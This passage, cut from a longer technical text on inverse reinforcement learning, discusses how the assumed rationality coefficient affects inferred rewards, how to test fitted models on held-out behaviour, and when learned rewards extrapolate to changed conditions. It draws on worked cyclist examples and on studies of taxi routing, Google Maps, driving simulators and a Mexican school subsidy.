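Even when the person chooses perfectly, the true reward need not maximise the likelihood for an assumed $\hat\beta$. According to the first proposition, it does so for any $\hat\beta$, which would make an underestimate harmless even with an expert, but the printed proof leaves out the normalising sum (the sum over options in the formula). With the sum restored, the likelihood depends on how much better the chosen option is than the others, and a false reward can exaggerate that difference. Suppose a perfect cyclist takes route A at junction 1, where it saves four minutes and adds one crossing. Under her true reward, with weights of length 1, route A is better by 0.89, which gives her choice a likelihood of 71% when $\hat\beta=1$. A reward that ignores crossings makes route A better by 4 and gives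 a likelihood of 98%. Further choices would be evidence against some false rewards, but they wouldn't in general make the true one the most likely.

The proposition is guaranteed to hold only at the two extremes of $\hat\beta$. When $\hat\beta=0$, all rewards are equally likely. As $\hat\beta$ grows without limit, the likelihood approaches 1 for every reward that makes the person's choice the single best option. The true reward is one of these if the best option is unique. Between these extremes, a low $\hat\beta$ can favour the wrong reward even when the person makes no mistakes.

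The second proposition is that a higher $\hat\beta$ makes the posterior more confident, in the sense of lower entropy. The proof again covers only the extremes. When $\hat\beta$ is zero, the posterior equals the prior, and as $\hat\beta$ tends to infinity, the posterior rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best. Confidence need not increase steadily in between. Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, with equal prior probability, and the route the cyclist took is better by 0.1 minutes under the first and by 10 minutes under the second. When $\hat\beta=1$, their posterior probabilities are 34% and 66% respectively. As $\hat\beta$ grows further, her choice becomes nearly certain under both rewards, so both probabilities return to 50%.

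According to the third proposition, if the person mistakenly picks an option that is worse than the best one by $d$, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as $\hat\beta$ rises. The proof shows only that the likelihood is at most $e^{-\hat\beta d}$, so it can rise before it falls. Suppose the cyclist takes the second-best of three routes, which is one minute slower than the best, while the third is ten minutes slower. Under the true reward, her choice has a probability of 33% when $\hat\beta=0$ and 42% when $\hat\beta=0.2$, because a little rationality makes the slowest route much less likely. The probability then falls to 27% when $\hat\beta=1$ and 0.7% when $\hat\beta=5$.

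This last point is the sound part of the argument. With a high $\hat\beta$, a single slip can outweigh many sensible choices, though the problem is milder than when a researcher assumes that people are perfect. A low $\hat\beta$ limits how much any one choice can distort the inferred reward, which matters most when few choices have been observed.

Underestimating $\beta$ can still distort the weights. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting it too low raised the squared error of the inferred rewards, even though regret barely changed. In the cyclist's case, $\beta=0.5$ lowered the inferred penalty for a crossing from two minutes to one, while $\beta=5$ raised it by only 30%. Which error leads to worse decisions depends on the choices she faces next. If a route saves five minutes and adds two crossings, she should take it, and only overestimating $\beta$ leads to the wrong choice. If it saves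 only three minutes, she should not take it, and only underestimating $\beta$ leads to the wrong choice. Collecting more of the same data would not remove either error.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a separate test from August 2026. It used simulated demonstrators with four values of $\beta$, from random to optimal, and paired each true value with each assumed value. The test used 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, with 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the method did best when the assumed demonstrator was noisier than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating $\beta$ was better than overestimating it.

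The agreement is useful because this method uses softmax over $Q^*$ and limits the size of rewards through a Gaussian prior, whereas Ghosal and colleagues used soft values and rewards of length 1. But the second test compared the probability the learner gave the truly optimal action with the probability the demonstrator gave it. This differs from regret because a learner can rank the actions correctly and still give the best one too little probability. Both tests support using a slightly low estimate of the coefficient when there are only a handful of demonstrations, but they don't justify a large underestimate when a researcher has plenty of data and wants to know how a person trades one thing against another.

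### Different kinds of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues recommend fitting a separate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback, because people may be careful when comparing two finished paths but clumsy when steering. The fitted values affect both which questions to ask and how to interpret the answers. Their program picked the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer would change the probabilities it assigns to possible rewards.

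A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, and in the simulations it was the most informative type of feedback when people were highly rational. With noisier people, comparisons were more informative, even when $\beta$ was the same for both. A noisy person who can take any path often takes one that reveals little about what they want, while a well-chosen comparison leaves out such paths.

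The researchers then gave the program the correct coefficients for only one of its two tasks, choosing questions or interpreting the answers. In one test, $\beta$ was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, while the program's default was 1 for all three. Correct values were particularly important for choosing questions in this test, because the default treated comparisons as no more reliable than the other kinds of feedback. In another test, demonstrations were the most reliable feedback and the default of 10 was too high for all three kinds. The program mostly asked for demonstrations even with the default, so correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

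### Different people and places

When several people share a goal but differ in skill, a researcher can give each their own coefficient. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, go further and let each person have a slightly different reward. Person $i$ acts on the weights $\theta+\epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is common to everyone and $\epsilon_i$ is a personal deviation, and chooses with coefficient $\beta_i$. The method fits all of these by maximum likelihood. The gradient for the shared weights is

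$$\nabla_\theta \log L = \sum_i \beta_i\,\big(\text{observed features}_i - \text{expected features}_i\big),$$

so people with a higher coefficient have more influence on the shared reward. The fit raises $\beta_i$ when person $i$ earned more, by their own reward, than the model expected, and lowers it when they earned less. This is the same balance that determines $\beta$ in a calibration task.

Such a fit can determine only relative coefficients, because doubling all the weights and deviations and halving every coefficient leaves everyone's predicted behaviour unchanged. Even the ratios between coefficients depend on how the researcher restricts the personal deviations. Suppose a second cyclist's products are 1.386 for a minute and 0.693 for a crossing, the reverse of the first cyclist's. Set the shared weights to 1 for a minute and 2 for a crossing, so that the first cyclist's $\beta$ is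 0.69. Many coefficients then fit the second cyclist's choices perfectly, each with different deviations from the shared weights. Her $\beta$ is 0.87 if the researcher minimises the sum of squared deviations, and 1.39 if the researcher minimises the sum of absolute deviations. The two fits predict identical choices, but she appears only slightly more careful than the first cyclist in one and twice as careful in the other.

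Beliaev and Pedarsani recognise that the best fit is not unique, and that the likelihood allows the shared reward to be zero and the personal deviations to explain everything. In their larger experiments they penalise squared deviations to discourage this. In a simulated grid with five imperfect demonstrators, their method's policies did 30% better on average than those from ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators had large personal deviations and little noise. On a simulated moon-landing task with noisy and biased demonstrators, the method scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for the same algorithm without the personal terms. It had no advantage when the demonstrations were clean. These experiments measured how well the policies performed, so they are better evidence that the method filters out bad demonstrations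 than that its coefficients measure each person's skill.

A researcher could also assign the coefficients in advance, for instance by giving beginners a low one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that this can fail badly even when one demonstrator is nearly perfect. In their counterexample, demonstrators choose once between a good and a bad action. Suppose one expert takes the good action 95% of the time, each beginner always takes the bad one, and the researcher gives the expert ten times the beginners' coefficient. When the two actions have equal reward, the expert's data push the estimate towards the good action with a force of $0.45\,\beta_{\text{expert}}$, and each beginner's data push it the other way with a force of $0.5\,\beta_{\text{beginner}}$. Ten beginners are enough to make the bad action look better.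 Giving the expert a higher coefficient only raises the number of beginners needed.

Estimating the coefficients would not solve this problem, because a rationality coefficient can describe people who are careless but not people who reliably make the same mistake. Suppose someone always takes the bad action. If the good action is better, the best non-negative coefficient for that person is zero, which predicts their choices only half the time. If the bad action is better, a high coefficient predicts their choices almost perfectly. Given equally long records, one such beginner would be enough to make the fitted reward favour the bad action, because the beginner is more consistent than the expert.

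Kim and colleagues propose a method that requires no model of noise. The user sets an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the optimum, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all these limits. They tested it on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They scored each inferred reward by how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the optimum under that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. Maximum entropy IRL used $\beta=1$ for everyone, so the result doesn't show how it would have performed with fitted coefficients. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial and error, which replaces a guess about noise with a guess about how much reward each person loses.

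One person can also be more careful in some situations than in others. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of taxi drivers looking for customers, who may choose more or less carefully in different parts of a city. Their model has a temperature $\mu(s)$ for each state, so that $\beta(s)=1/\mu(s)$, and the soft Bellman equation becomes

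$$V(s) = \mu(s)\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\mu(s)\big), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\mu(s))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\mu(s))}.$$

The temperature can depend on features of the state, such as how busy the area is. The algorithm first fits a rough reward, then adjusts the reward and the temperatures together to maximise the likelihood. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL is the special case in which every state has the same temperature.

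The extra flexibility makes noise harder to separate from preference, just as it does with several people. Suppose the cyclist's choices respond half as strongly to both minutes and crossings after dark as they do by day. If the reward weights must be the same at all hours, her fitted $\beta$ will halve at night. If the weights may also change with the light, the same choices could mean that she cares less about both when she is riding home. Bui and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier algorithms on human and simulated demonstrations, but these two explanations predict the same choices, so better imitation can't show which is correct.

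## Testing a fit on held-out behaviour

A model nearly always predicts the choices used to fit it better than it predicts new ones. Suppose the cyclist's record includes a fourth junction that she passed only twice, taking route A both times. A table that copies the observed shares gives route A a probability of 100% there, which fits those two choices perfectly. The first time she takes route B, the table's negative log-likelihood becomes infinite. Researchers therefore keep some recorded behaviour out of the fit and use it only for testing.

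### What to hold out

The simplest method is to set aside trips at random. But if the cyclist commutes along the same streets every day, almost every test trip has a near-copy among the training trips, so a model that has memorised her routes scores as well as one that has learned why she takes them. Setting aside single turns at random is worse, because the turns just before and after a test turn share its traffic, weather and destination.

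Holding out later trips tests whether a model fitted to earlier trips predicts future ones, which is usually what matters in practice. It also picks up changes that affect the person, such as a new bicycle that makes hills easier. It reveals little about whether the model generalises beyond routine trips, since next month's commute looks much like this month's.

Holding out other people tests whether everyone shares the same reward weights and rationality coefficient, so a poor score on new people may only mean that people differ. Suppose half of all cyclists always take route A at a junction and the other half always take route B. A model fitted to all of them gives each route a probability of 50% and predicts a new cyclist's choice no better than a coin toss, although a model fitted to her own past choices would predict it perfectly.

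Holding out places is the hardest test for a model that only copies observed behaviour. If the record contains nothing from junction 3, a table of observed shares cannot predict her choice there, but fitted reward weights can predict it from the minutes and crossings. The same is largely true of new destinations.

Researchers who try many versions of a model need a third set of behaviour, separate from the training and test sets, to choose among them. If they chose by test score, they would pick the version that happened to suit the test trips, and its score would overstate how well it predicts new trips.

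### Measures of fit

The negative log-likelihood on held-out choices has the same formula as in fitting, which is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to each choice. Guessing at random among $k$ options scores $\log k$, which is 0.693 for two options and 1.609 for five. Some researchers add up the terms for a whole trip instead of averaging over choices, so scores from different studies are often not comparable.

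Top-choice accuracy is the share of choices in which the person took the action with the highest predicted probability. An exact match is a strict test for whole routes, so researchers also measure overlap. If the cyclist's route and the predicted route each have ten streets of equal length and share eight, they match on 80% of the distance. Intersection over union, which divides the number of shared streets by the number of distinct streets across both routes, gives 8/12, or 67%.

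A researcher can also run the fitted policy in a simulator and compare the results with real behaviour, such as how often simulated and real pedestrians get across a road. In a simulation, the policy's mistakes accumulate. The other measures miss this because the model predicts one recorded choice at a time, starting each prediction from where the person really was.

A model's score on held-out data should be compared with that of a simple baseline. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reported a preliminary test on time-use diaries from 12,248 Americans, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They measured the negative log-likelihood of a whole day in bits. Random guessing scored 1,201, their reward-based model scored 118, and a model that predicted the next activity from only the current one scored 123. Nearly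 all of the improvement over random guessing therefore came from the fact that people mostly carry on with what they are doing.

### When accuracy and likelihood disagree

The model fitted to the cyclist's choices at junctions 1 and 2 predicts that she will take route A at junction 3 two times in three. Suppose she then passes junction 3 on 100 mornings and takes route A on 65 of them. The table shows the score for this prediction and for predictions made with the same ratio of weights but a different $\beta$.

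| $\beta$ | Predicted share taking A | Top-choice accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the fitted value | 59% | 65% | 0.656 |
| Fitted value | 67% | 65% | 0.648 |
| Twice the fitted value | 80% | 65% | 0.708 |
| Ten times the fitted value | 99.9% | 65% | 2.427 |

Accuracy is the same in every row because route A is always the model's first choice, but the likelihood changes a great deal. With $\beta$ doubled, the model scores 0.708, which is worse than a coin toss at 0.693, even though its first choice is still right more often than not. The fitted model scores 0.648, so over 100 mornings it gives her choices about 400 times the probability that the doubled one does.

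Top-choice accuracy therefore can't test a rationality coefficient in a one-off choice. It may be enough for an app that recommends a single route, but a traffic planner who wants to know how many cyclists will use each street needs accurate probabilities, as does anyone who wants to interpret $\beta$.

A few choices to which the model gave very low probability can dominate the average negative log-likelihood. If a model gives one of 100 held-out choices a probability of $e^{-230}$, that choice alone adds 2.3 to the average, however good the other 99 predictions are.

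### Parameter recovery

Good predictions don't guarantee that the fitted parameters are close to the true ones. Nobody knows a real person's reward weights, but a researcher can simulate people with known weights, fit the model to their choices and check whether the fitted weights match the known ones. This is called parameter recovery. The simulated data should be as long as the real record and cover the same situations.

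For the cyclist, the researcher would set the products of $\beta$ and the costs to 0.693 for a minute and 1.386 for a crossing, then simulate 100 mornings at each of junctions 1 and 2. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the estimates would fall between 0.4 and 1.0 for a minute and between 0.5 and 2.3 for a crossing. The predicted share for route A at junction 3 would range from about 51% to 79%, so the close agreement above between 67% and 65% is partly luck.

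With only ten mornings at each junction, about one simulated cyclist in nine would take route A every time at junction 1, and both estimates would be infinite. It is better to discover this before collecting the data. Recovery can also reveal an identification problem, because fitting $\beta$ and the size of the weights as separate parameters will give different pairs of values depending on where the search starts.

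Like the bus managers in the GLADIUS test, the simulated people choose exactly as the demonstrator model assumes, so recovering their weights is no evidence that real people choose that way. The test can still rule out a method, because if a method can't find the right weights when its own assumptions are true, there is no reason to trust the weights it finds for people.

### Predicting routes

Ziebart and colleagues split the recording of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used 20% of the remainder for training and 80% (7,403 trips) for testing. Because they split the data by trip rather than by driver, most test trips were new journeys by drivers whose other trips were in the training data. They gave the model the start and end of each test trip, and it predicted the route.

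On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, but only 53% of the predictions matched at least 90% of the distance. Any two sensible routes between the same points tend to share some streets, so even predicting the fastest route, with speeds estimated from the type of road, matched 72.4% of the distance. Learning the reward therefore added about six percentage points over this baseline.

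The likelihood comparison in that study favoured the trajectory model over softmax on $Q^*$, but this result is less certain than the route matches because Ziebart and colleagues describe the log probabilities in one place as those of the training trips and in another as those of the withheld trips. If they come from the training trips, they measure how well the models fit data they were trained on, not how well they predict new trips.

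The Google Maps study is far larger, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. It used two weeks of trips by people navigating with the app, split by date so that the fit and the test covered different periods. The study excluded trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, which probably made the remaining behaviour easier to predict. Many of the drivers were presumably following the app's directions, which would favour rewards similar to those the app already used.

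*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compares methods in nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, before training a global model. The fastest route exactly matched 40.3% of car trips in those cities, and adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the share to 42.7%. The next table gives the results for learned rewards. Each cell shows the share of car trips matched exactly, then the negative log-likelihood. "Limited horizon" is the method described earlier that applies the soft calculation for a set number of steps and assumes the best route after that.

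| Reward function | Softmax over $Q^*$ | Maximum entropy | Limited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the features | 45.2%, 3.93 | 45.2%, 4.44 | 45.5%, 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.2%, 3.62 | 45.4%, 3.73 | 46.3%, 3.59 |
| Separate number for each link in the road network | 49.0%, 26.84 | 49.2%, 26.75 | 49.3%, 26.75 |
| Neural network plus separate numbers | 49.9%, 2.97 | 50.1%, 2.89 | 50.3%, 2.88 |

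The third row is a real case in which accuracy rose while likelihood fell. Under softmax over $Q^*$, replacing the linear reward with a separate number for each link raised the share of exact matches from 45.2% to 49.0%, but it also raised the negative log-likelihood from 3.93 to 26.84. If these scores are totals for a whole route, as their size suggests, the typical probability of a recorded route fell from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 450 billion.

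This could happen because the effective $\beta$ is too high, as at junction 3, or because a few predictions are very bad. One route in a hundred scoring 2,300 worse could raise the average by 23. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the model is good at picking the best route but very bad at estimating how likely the others are. The engineers cared about picking the best route, because the app displays it. Adding a neural network to the separate numbers gave the best results on both measures.

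The choice of reward function also affected accuracy much more than the choice of demonstrator model. Replacing the linear reward with the richest one raised accuracy by almost five percentage points, while changing the demonstrator model raised it by less than one. On 360,000 test routes, the limited-horizon method beat the next best by 0.23 points for cars ($p=0.051$) and 0.18 points for mopeds and other two-wheelers ($p=0.122$).

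Likelihood does not clearly favour any one demonstrator model either. With a linear reward, softmax over $Q^*$ beat maximum entropy, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result. With the richest reward, maximum entropy was slightly better for cars (2.89 against 2.97) and clearly worse for two-wheelers (2.92 against 2.69). Three accounts of how people plan predict routes about equally well, so route prediction is a weak way to decide between them.

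In the global test, the learned reward matched 49.6% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with penalties. The 16% improvement in route quality mentioned at the start is the relative increase in exact matches, and about half of the trips still differed somewhere from the predicted route. The engineers also tested each region's reward in other regions, where it predicted less well. They attribute this to local preferences, but local map errors could have the same effect, because a reward fitted to compensate for one city's errors will be wrong elsewhere.

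### Predicting moves in a game

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested models of much faster decisions. In one simulator, 52 people guided a figure across busy roads within 30 seconds, and at each moment they could wait or move in one of four directions. In another, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and could change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

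The pedestrians all faced the same 40 maps, and the drivers all faced the same 22 traffic scenarios. Kim and colleagues withheld eight maps and four scenarios, which they chose before any evaluation to cover a range of difficulty. They fitted a separate model to each person using the remaining episodes, so the test measures how well each model predicts the same person's behaviour in new situations.

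The result of a held-out test depends on how the data are split. In one set of pedestrian runs, the negative log-likelihood was 1.51 on withheld maps, but about 1.35 on random moves from the training maps that had been kept out of only the last stage of fitting. Some of that gap arises because earlier stages had already used those moves, a leak that withholding whole maps prevents.

The study's main idea is that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance depends on the situation. Standard adversarial IRL (AIRL) assumes that people add up reward over the entire future. Kim and colleagues instead trained four policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up reward over a fixed number of steps, called its depth here, and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians, and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for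 drivers. Another network, the router, sets the weight given to each depth in each situation.

On held-out episodes, the new method raised top-choice accuracy from 54.9% to 64.7% for pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for drivers. The negative log-likelihood fell from 15.7 to 1.58 for pedestrians and from 4.42 to 1.51 for drivers.

Results from one of the highway training runs show where the improvement came from. The last two rows are simple baselines calculated from the drivers' actions, 79.4% of which were to do nothing.

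| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Top-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 4.39 | 62.4% |
| One depth (12 steps) | 2.69 | 65.1% |
| Four depths, equal weights | 1.53 | 68.8% |
| Four depths, weights depending on the situation | 1.44 | 72.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.62 | 79.4% |
| Random guess among five actions | 1.61 | 20% |
| Average share of each action, ignoring the road | 0.77 | 79.4% |

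Letting foresight vary with the situation accounted for a third of the gain in accuracy over standard AIRL, but only about 3% of the gain in likelihood. Most of the gain in likelihood came from shortening the horizon and mixing policies. Mixing helps almost automatically, because the mixture gives a move a very low probability only if all four policies do. Compared with equal weights, varying the weights improved the likelihood only slightly, but it did so for 43 of the 47 drivers.

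Always predicting "do nothing", regardless of the road, would have been right more often than any of the reward-learning models. Only the four-depth models had a better likelihood than a random guess, and even the best of them scored about twice as badly as the fixed shares. For pedestrians, giving waiting and moving forward their average shares and dividing the rest equally would also do better than the new method, scoring about 1.27 against 1.58 (lower is better). The comparison with standard AIRL is therefore good evidence that limited foresight improves this kind of model, but the improved model still predicts probabilities poorly.

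### Comparison with behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning predicted actions best on both of Kim and colleagues' tasks. For pedestrians, its top-choice accuracy was 68.9% and its negative log-likelihood was 0.95. Its likelihood was better than the new method's for all 52 people. Its accuracy fell more between training and testing than the new method's did, from 76.5% to 68.8% in one run, but its training accuracy was high enough that it was still more accurate in testing.

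This is partly because the methods optimise different things. Cloning directly maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions. AIRL trains a policy to collect the learned reward, and such a policy can put far too much probability on its most likely action.

On road networks, by contrast, reward-based models have predicted behaviour better than direct models. Ziebart and colleagues compared a version of their taxi model that included congestion, accidents and time of day with models that predicted the next turn directly from the destination and the preceding streets. The reward-based model matched 82.6% of the distance, and the direct models about 62%. The extra traffic information can't explain most of that gap, because just predicting the fastest route matched 72.5%. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) found that a version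 of AIRL predicted taxi routes in Shanghai better than behaviour cloning and conventional choice models did, even for destinations absent from the training data. Their reward function can change with the destination, so it is less like a fixed set of preferences than the weights Ziebart and colleagues estimated.

The amount of repetition probably explains the difference. A typical highway driver supplied about 8,000 training moves, all in pursuit of the same goal, and 11 numbers described each situation, so a direct model had plenty of data to copy the driver's behaviour. A taxi driver may go to a particular address only once, which leaves a direct model almost nothing to copy. A model with a reward function can still plan a route there using weights learned from other trips.

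Cloning also looked weaker when the fitted policies were run in simulation. Real pedestrians got across in 52% of the held-out episodes. Simulated pedestrians succeeded 14 percentage points less often with the cloned policy and 8 points more often with the limited-foresight method. On the highway, the simulated crash rate differed from the driver's own by an average of 26 points under cloning and 17 points under the limited-foresight method.

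A simple rule based on the time until a car would arrive shows most clearly why simulation is worthwhile. The rule predicted pedestrians' individual moves with a better likelihood score than the limited-foresight method (1.17 against 1.58, where lower is better). Simulated pedestrians following the rule also waited and moved about as often as real people did, but they moved at the wrong times, so nearly every crossing ended in a collision.

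Two things weaken the case for reward learning here. Each person had only eight held-out episodes, so even a perfect model would miss a pedestrian's observed success rate by 12 points on average. Kim and colleagues also trained all the AIRL policies, but not the behaviour cloning ones, with the game's own penalty for collisions and, in the pedestrian task, its bonus for success. The AIRL policies may therefore have avoided cars partly because of the added penalty, and not because the learned reward captured people's fear of being hit.

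### What the score leaves open

A good score on held-out trips is evidence that the fitted policy describes these people's choices in situations like those tested, but it is much weaker evidence that the fitted reward is correct. On new mornings when the lift bridge is working as usual, the true, shaped and trivial rewards from the earlier example all give the cyclist a 27% chance of taking it. All three get the best possible score, 0.58, so we can't use this test to distinguish between them.

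A reward can predict behaviour better without describing preferences better, as happened when Google fitted a separate number for each road link. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fit gave it a large positive reward. This improved the predicted routes, but the reward made up for the map error and didn't reflect a special liking for the road. If someone corrected the map and kept the learned reward, the app would send too many people down that road.

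Two methods can also agree on a reward that is wrong. For each person, Kim and colleagues compared the reward from their method with the one from standard AIRL. The correlation averaged about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, even though one method's predictions were much better than the other's. Both methods use the same general design and data, so they could share the same errors. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the learned reward as a description of each person within one environment, and don't claim that it is the true reward or would carry over to another environment.

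They also ran a recovery test on the inferred depth of planning, simulating new behaviour from each pedestrian's fitted router and fitting the router again to that behaviour. The difference in depth between dangerous and safe situations was recovered well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the original and recovered values. The correlation was lower, at 0.59, for a measure of how much depth varied across situations. When they simulated people whose depth did not depend on the situation, this measure should have been zero, but its median was 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the original routers.

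That second measure was the one that correlated with anxiety in the real data ($-0.30$, $p=0.03$). The correlation was still $-0.24$ in the simulations where depth didn't depend on the situation, so it can arise without the variation the measure seems to capture. It also depended on how long the researchers trained the router. The version that predicted held-out moves best, with a score of 1.50, showed almost no correlation with anxiety ($-0.08$). After 10,000 training steps, the correlation reached $-0.34$, but the held-out score had worsened to 2.20 while the fit to the training data kept improving. The researchers reported a version trained for 500 steps, a compromise they chose partly because its depth measures were consistent between training runs.

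These recovery tests kept the four policies fixed and refitted only the router, so they don't show whether the method could recover a known reward. They also can't separate a change in how far ahead a pedestrian looks from a change in noise, because a pedestrian who always looks equally far ahead but chooses more erratically near cars could produce the same result.

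## Using a fitted reward in new situations and under stronger optimisation

A fitted reward can pass an ordinary held-out test and still fail in use, because the test has the same environment as the training data and people who choose just as noisily. Many uses change one of these conditions. For example, a city may want to predict how people will travel after it changes the roads, or a programmer may want a machine to pursue the reward more consistently than the person did.

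### When the transitions change

Suppose the cyclist can start her trip through the park, which leads to a steep hill, or along the high street, which leads to a flat road. A researcher gives each street its own reward instead of building the rewards from features. The table shows two reward functions, measured in minutes, that fit her behaviour equally well with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=1$. The city then builds a path so that the park leads to the flat road instead of the hill.

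| Reward function | Park | Hill | High street | Flat road | Takes park now | Takes park with new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −4 | −6 | −5 | −4 | 27% | 73% |
| False | −8 | −2 | −5 | −4 | 27% | 5% |

The false reward moves four minutes of the hill's unpleasantness into the park, which is an example of potential shaping. While the park always leads to the hill, only the total of −10 matters. The new path avoids the hill but still goes through the park, so the false reward still applies the four-minute penalty there, when it should have disappeared with the hill. It therefore predicts that fewer people will ride through the park, when many more will. Behaviour cloning would still predict 27%, which is also wrong but closer to the truth, so a wrong reward can give worse predictions than using no reward.

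### Predictions that don't depend on the choice of reward

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the record, so a researcher can make them without knowing which reward is true. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which ones. Let $R_a$ be the list of rewards for action $a$ in every state and $T_a$ the table of its transition probabilities. If the researcher knows the transitions, the discount factor and the distribution of the noise, behaviour determines

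$$(I-\gamma T_a)^{-1}R_a - (I-\gamma T_J)^{-1}R_J,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is any action chosen for comparison. This is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ for ever, minus the total from taking action $J$ for ever. A prediction is safe if the researcher can calculate it from these differences alone. Adding a known amount to a reward changes the differences by a known amount. Changing the transitions alters the matrices, and the researcher can't calculate the new differences without knowing $R_a$ and $R_J$ separately.

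| Change | Same prediction from every reward that fits? |
|---|---|
| Add a preset amount to any reward | Yes |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes |
| Remove an action, with the other transitions unchanged | Yes |
| Change one action's reward by a percentage | No |
| Add an action | Only if its reward and transitions are suitable mixtures of existing ones |
| Change the transitions or the discount factor | Only in special cases |

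The last row has an important exception when the researcher can measure part of the reward. Suppose the researcher knows how many minutes rain adds to each route and has estimated the cyclist's penalty per minute. The researcher can then predict the cyclist's behaviour in a wetter climate, even if other parts of her reward are undetermined. This works because her choices don't affect the weather, and the weather affects only the part of the reward that the researcher has estimated. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about changed transitions are of this kind. Such predictions are sound if the assumed form of the reward is correct.

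A simulated firm shows how much the type of change matters. In each period the firm chooses whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter, pays a fixed cost while active, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on all three, so they usually set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero, and either choice reproduces the firm's behaviour exactly.

| | True reward | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
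|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with the entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| The same, with a new pattern of demand | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The subsidy of 0.9 and the 10% cut are the same policy under the true reward, but only the subsidy gives the same prediction in every column. With a discount factor of 0.95, entering and leaving one period later earns $0.95 \times 10 - 9 = 0.5$ under the true reward. It also earns 0.5 under both false rewards, which is why all three fit. A 10% cut raises this profit to 1.4 under the true reward. When the fixed cost is set to zero, the cut is worth 11.35 and the profit rises to 11.85, so the simulated firm enters and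 leaves repeatedly. When the scrap value is set to zero, the entry cost is negative, so cutting it by 10% makes entry slightly less attractive.

The same problem appeared in real data on American farmland, where Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two models of whether farmers plant crops. One set the unmeasured cost of leaving land without crops to zero. The other used the resale price of land to estimate the value of each state, and its estimates were inconsistent with those zeros. For a lasting 10% rise in crop returns, both models predicted the same increase in cropland, an elasticity of 0.57. The study then simulated a tax on fertiliser by raising the cost of replanting in proportion to what a farmer saves by resting the land for a year. The model with zeros predicted a 32% increase in cropland, while the model with land prices predicted a decrease. In the model with zeros, resting the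 land raised the cost of replanting from \$722 to \$2,584 an acre, so the "saving" was negative and the tax became a subsidy.

When fitted rewards disagree, a researcher can still report the range of their predictions, as Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In the park example, the range from these two rewards alone would be 5% to 73%, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to help the city much.

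### A school subsidy in Mexico

The best evidence on how well models of people extrapolate comes from tests that leave out all data from one policy and then predict behaviour under it. Todd and Wolpin (2002) explain in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* that a good fit to the original data is weaker evidence, because researchers often revise a model until it fits.

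Todd and Wolpin studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The average family received about \$55 a month, roughly a quarter of its income. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages where families could receive payments, and families in the other 186 could not. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling, child labour and having children. They used only data from the villages without payments and data collected in the other villages before payments began.

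None of these families had ever received a school subsidy, so the researchers used differences in children's wages to estimate how families would respond to one. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so a payment for attendance should have much the same effect as a lower wage. After fitting the model, the researchers simulated the subsidy. They report that the predicted effects were close to those in the experiment.

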